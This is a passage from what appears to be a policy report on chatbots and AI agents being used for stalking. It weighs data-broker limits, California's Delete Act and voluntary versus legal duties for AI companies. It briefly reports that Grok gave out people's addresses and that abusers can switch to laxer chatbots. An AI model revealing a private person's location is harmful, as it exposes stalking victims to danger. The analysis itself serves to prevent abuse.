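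Safeguards on hosted services would thus prevent some misuse and shift some to other tools. After the crackdown on stalkerware, many abusers seem to have moved to ordinary location-sharing apps, which took no extra skill. Switching from ChatGPT to a laxer chatbot is no harder than that, although switching to a privately run agent takes more effort. For now, weak rules at one popular company may therefore do more harm than the availability of downloadable models.

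### Limiting the data

A privately run agent still needs a source of information. The models in Chen and colleagues' test had almost no information about their targets without web search, so limiting the sources would also work against models that have no safeguards. Data brokers are the obvious place to start, since at least some of the addresses Grok gave out came from one.

AI companies could exclude people-search sites from the results their chatbots and agents read. This would require only a regularly updated list of sites, but it would inconvenience people with good reasons to search, and users could still visit the sites themselves.

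California's Delete Act of 2023 goes further by letting residents file one deletion request that applies to every data broker registered with the state. The system opened in January 2026, and since August brokers have had to check it at least every 45 days and delete the personal data of anyone who has filed a request. Previously, a woman who had moved to escape someone had to contact hundreds of companies herself.

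The law has gaps that matter for stalking. It covers only California residents, may miss brokers who ignore the registration rules, and exempts information that governments make public, which can include property records. Forty-five days is also a long wait for somebody who left home last night. If she is staying with a sister who has not filed a request, her new address may still appear under the sister's name.

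### Voluntary rules or legal duties

AI companies can reasonably argue that safeguards don't have to be perfect. OpenAI describes its policies as part of a system that also includes monitoring and enforcement. Most people keep a product's default settings, and a refusal or a question gives a jealous partner a moment to reconsider. A user who persists leaves a record. Crime prevention research gives this argument some support, though less for stalkers than for thieves. The companies can also point out that very strict rules would most harm survivors and others with good reasons to find people.

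Advocates reply that voluntary rules protect targets only as long as companies choose to enforce them, and Grok's record shows how far one company's choices can differ from the rest. Sherman, writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group, prefers regulatory guidelines, with industry best practice as a second choice. He expects AI companies to do little about data brokers, because they too depend on collecting public information from the web and lobby to keep doing so.

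Most of the National Network to End Domestic Violence's technology work helps survivors after the harm has happened, and the group sees rules for sellers as one of the few ways to prevent abuse. Its *A Preventive Win for Survivor Safety* welcomes the Federal Trade Commission's refusal to lift its ban on SpyFone's chief executive. The Commission cited the group's submission repeatedly and stressed that the ban deters other companies. Kaspersky's counts don't support the group's statement that stalkerware has become more common since 2021, but the group's argument for deterrence doesn't depend on that.

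Lawmakers could require AI companies to answer a target's report within a few days, preserve the account's records, have a person review the case, and tell her what they decided unless that would put somebody in danger. A court could check compliance from the dates alone. This duty would have required no new technology in Doe's case, and it would apply equally to companies with strict rules and those with hardly any. It would be more useful than a ban like SpyFone's, which doesn't suit a general chatbot that millions of people use for other things. It would also be more useful than a legal duty to detect every stalker, which would push companies to scan everyone's conversations and flag survivors along with stalkers.
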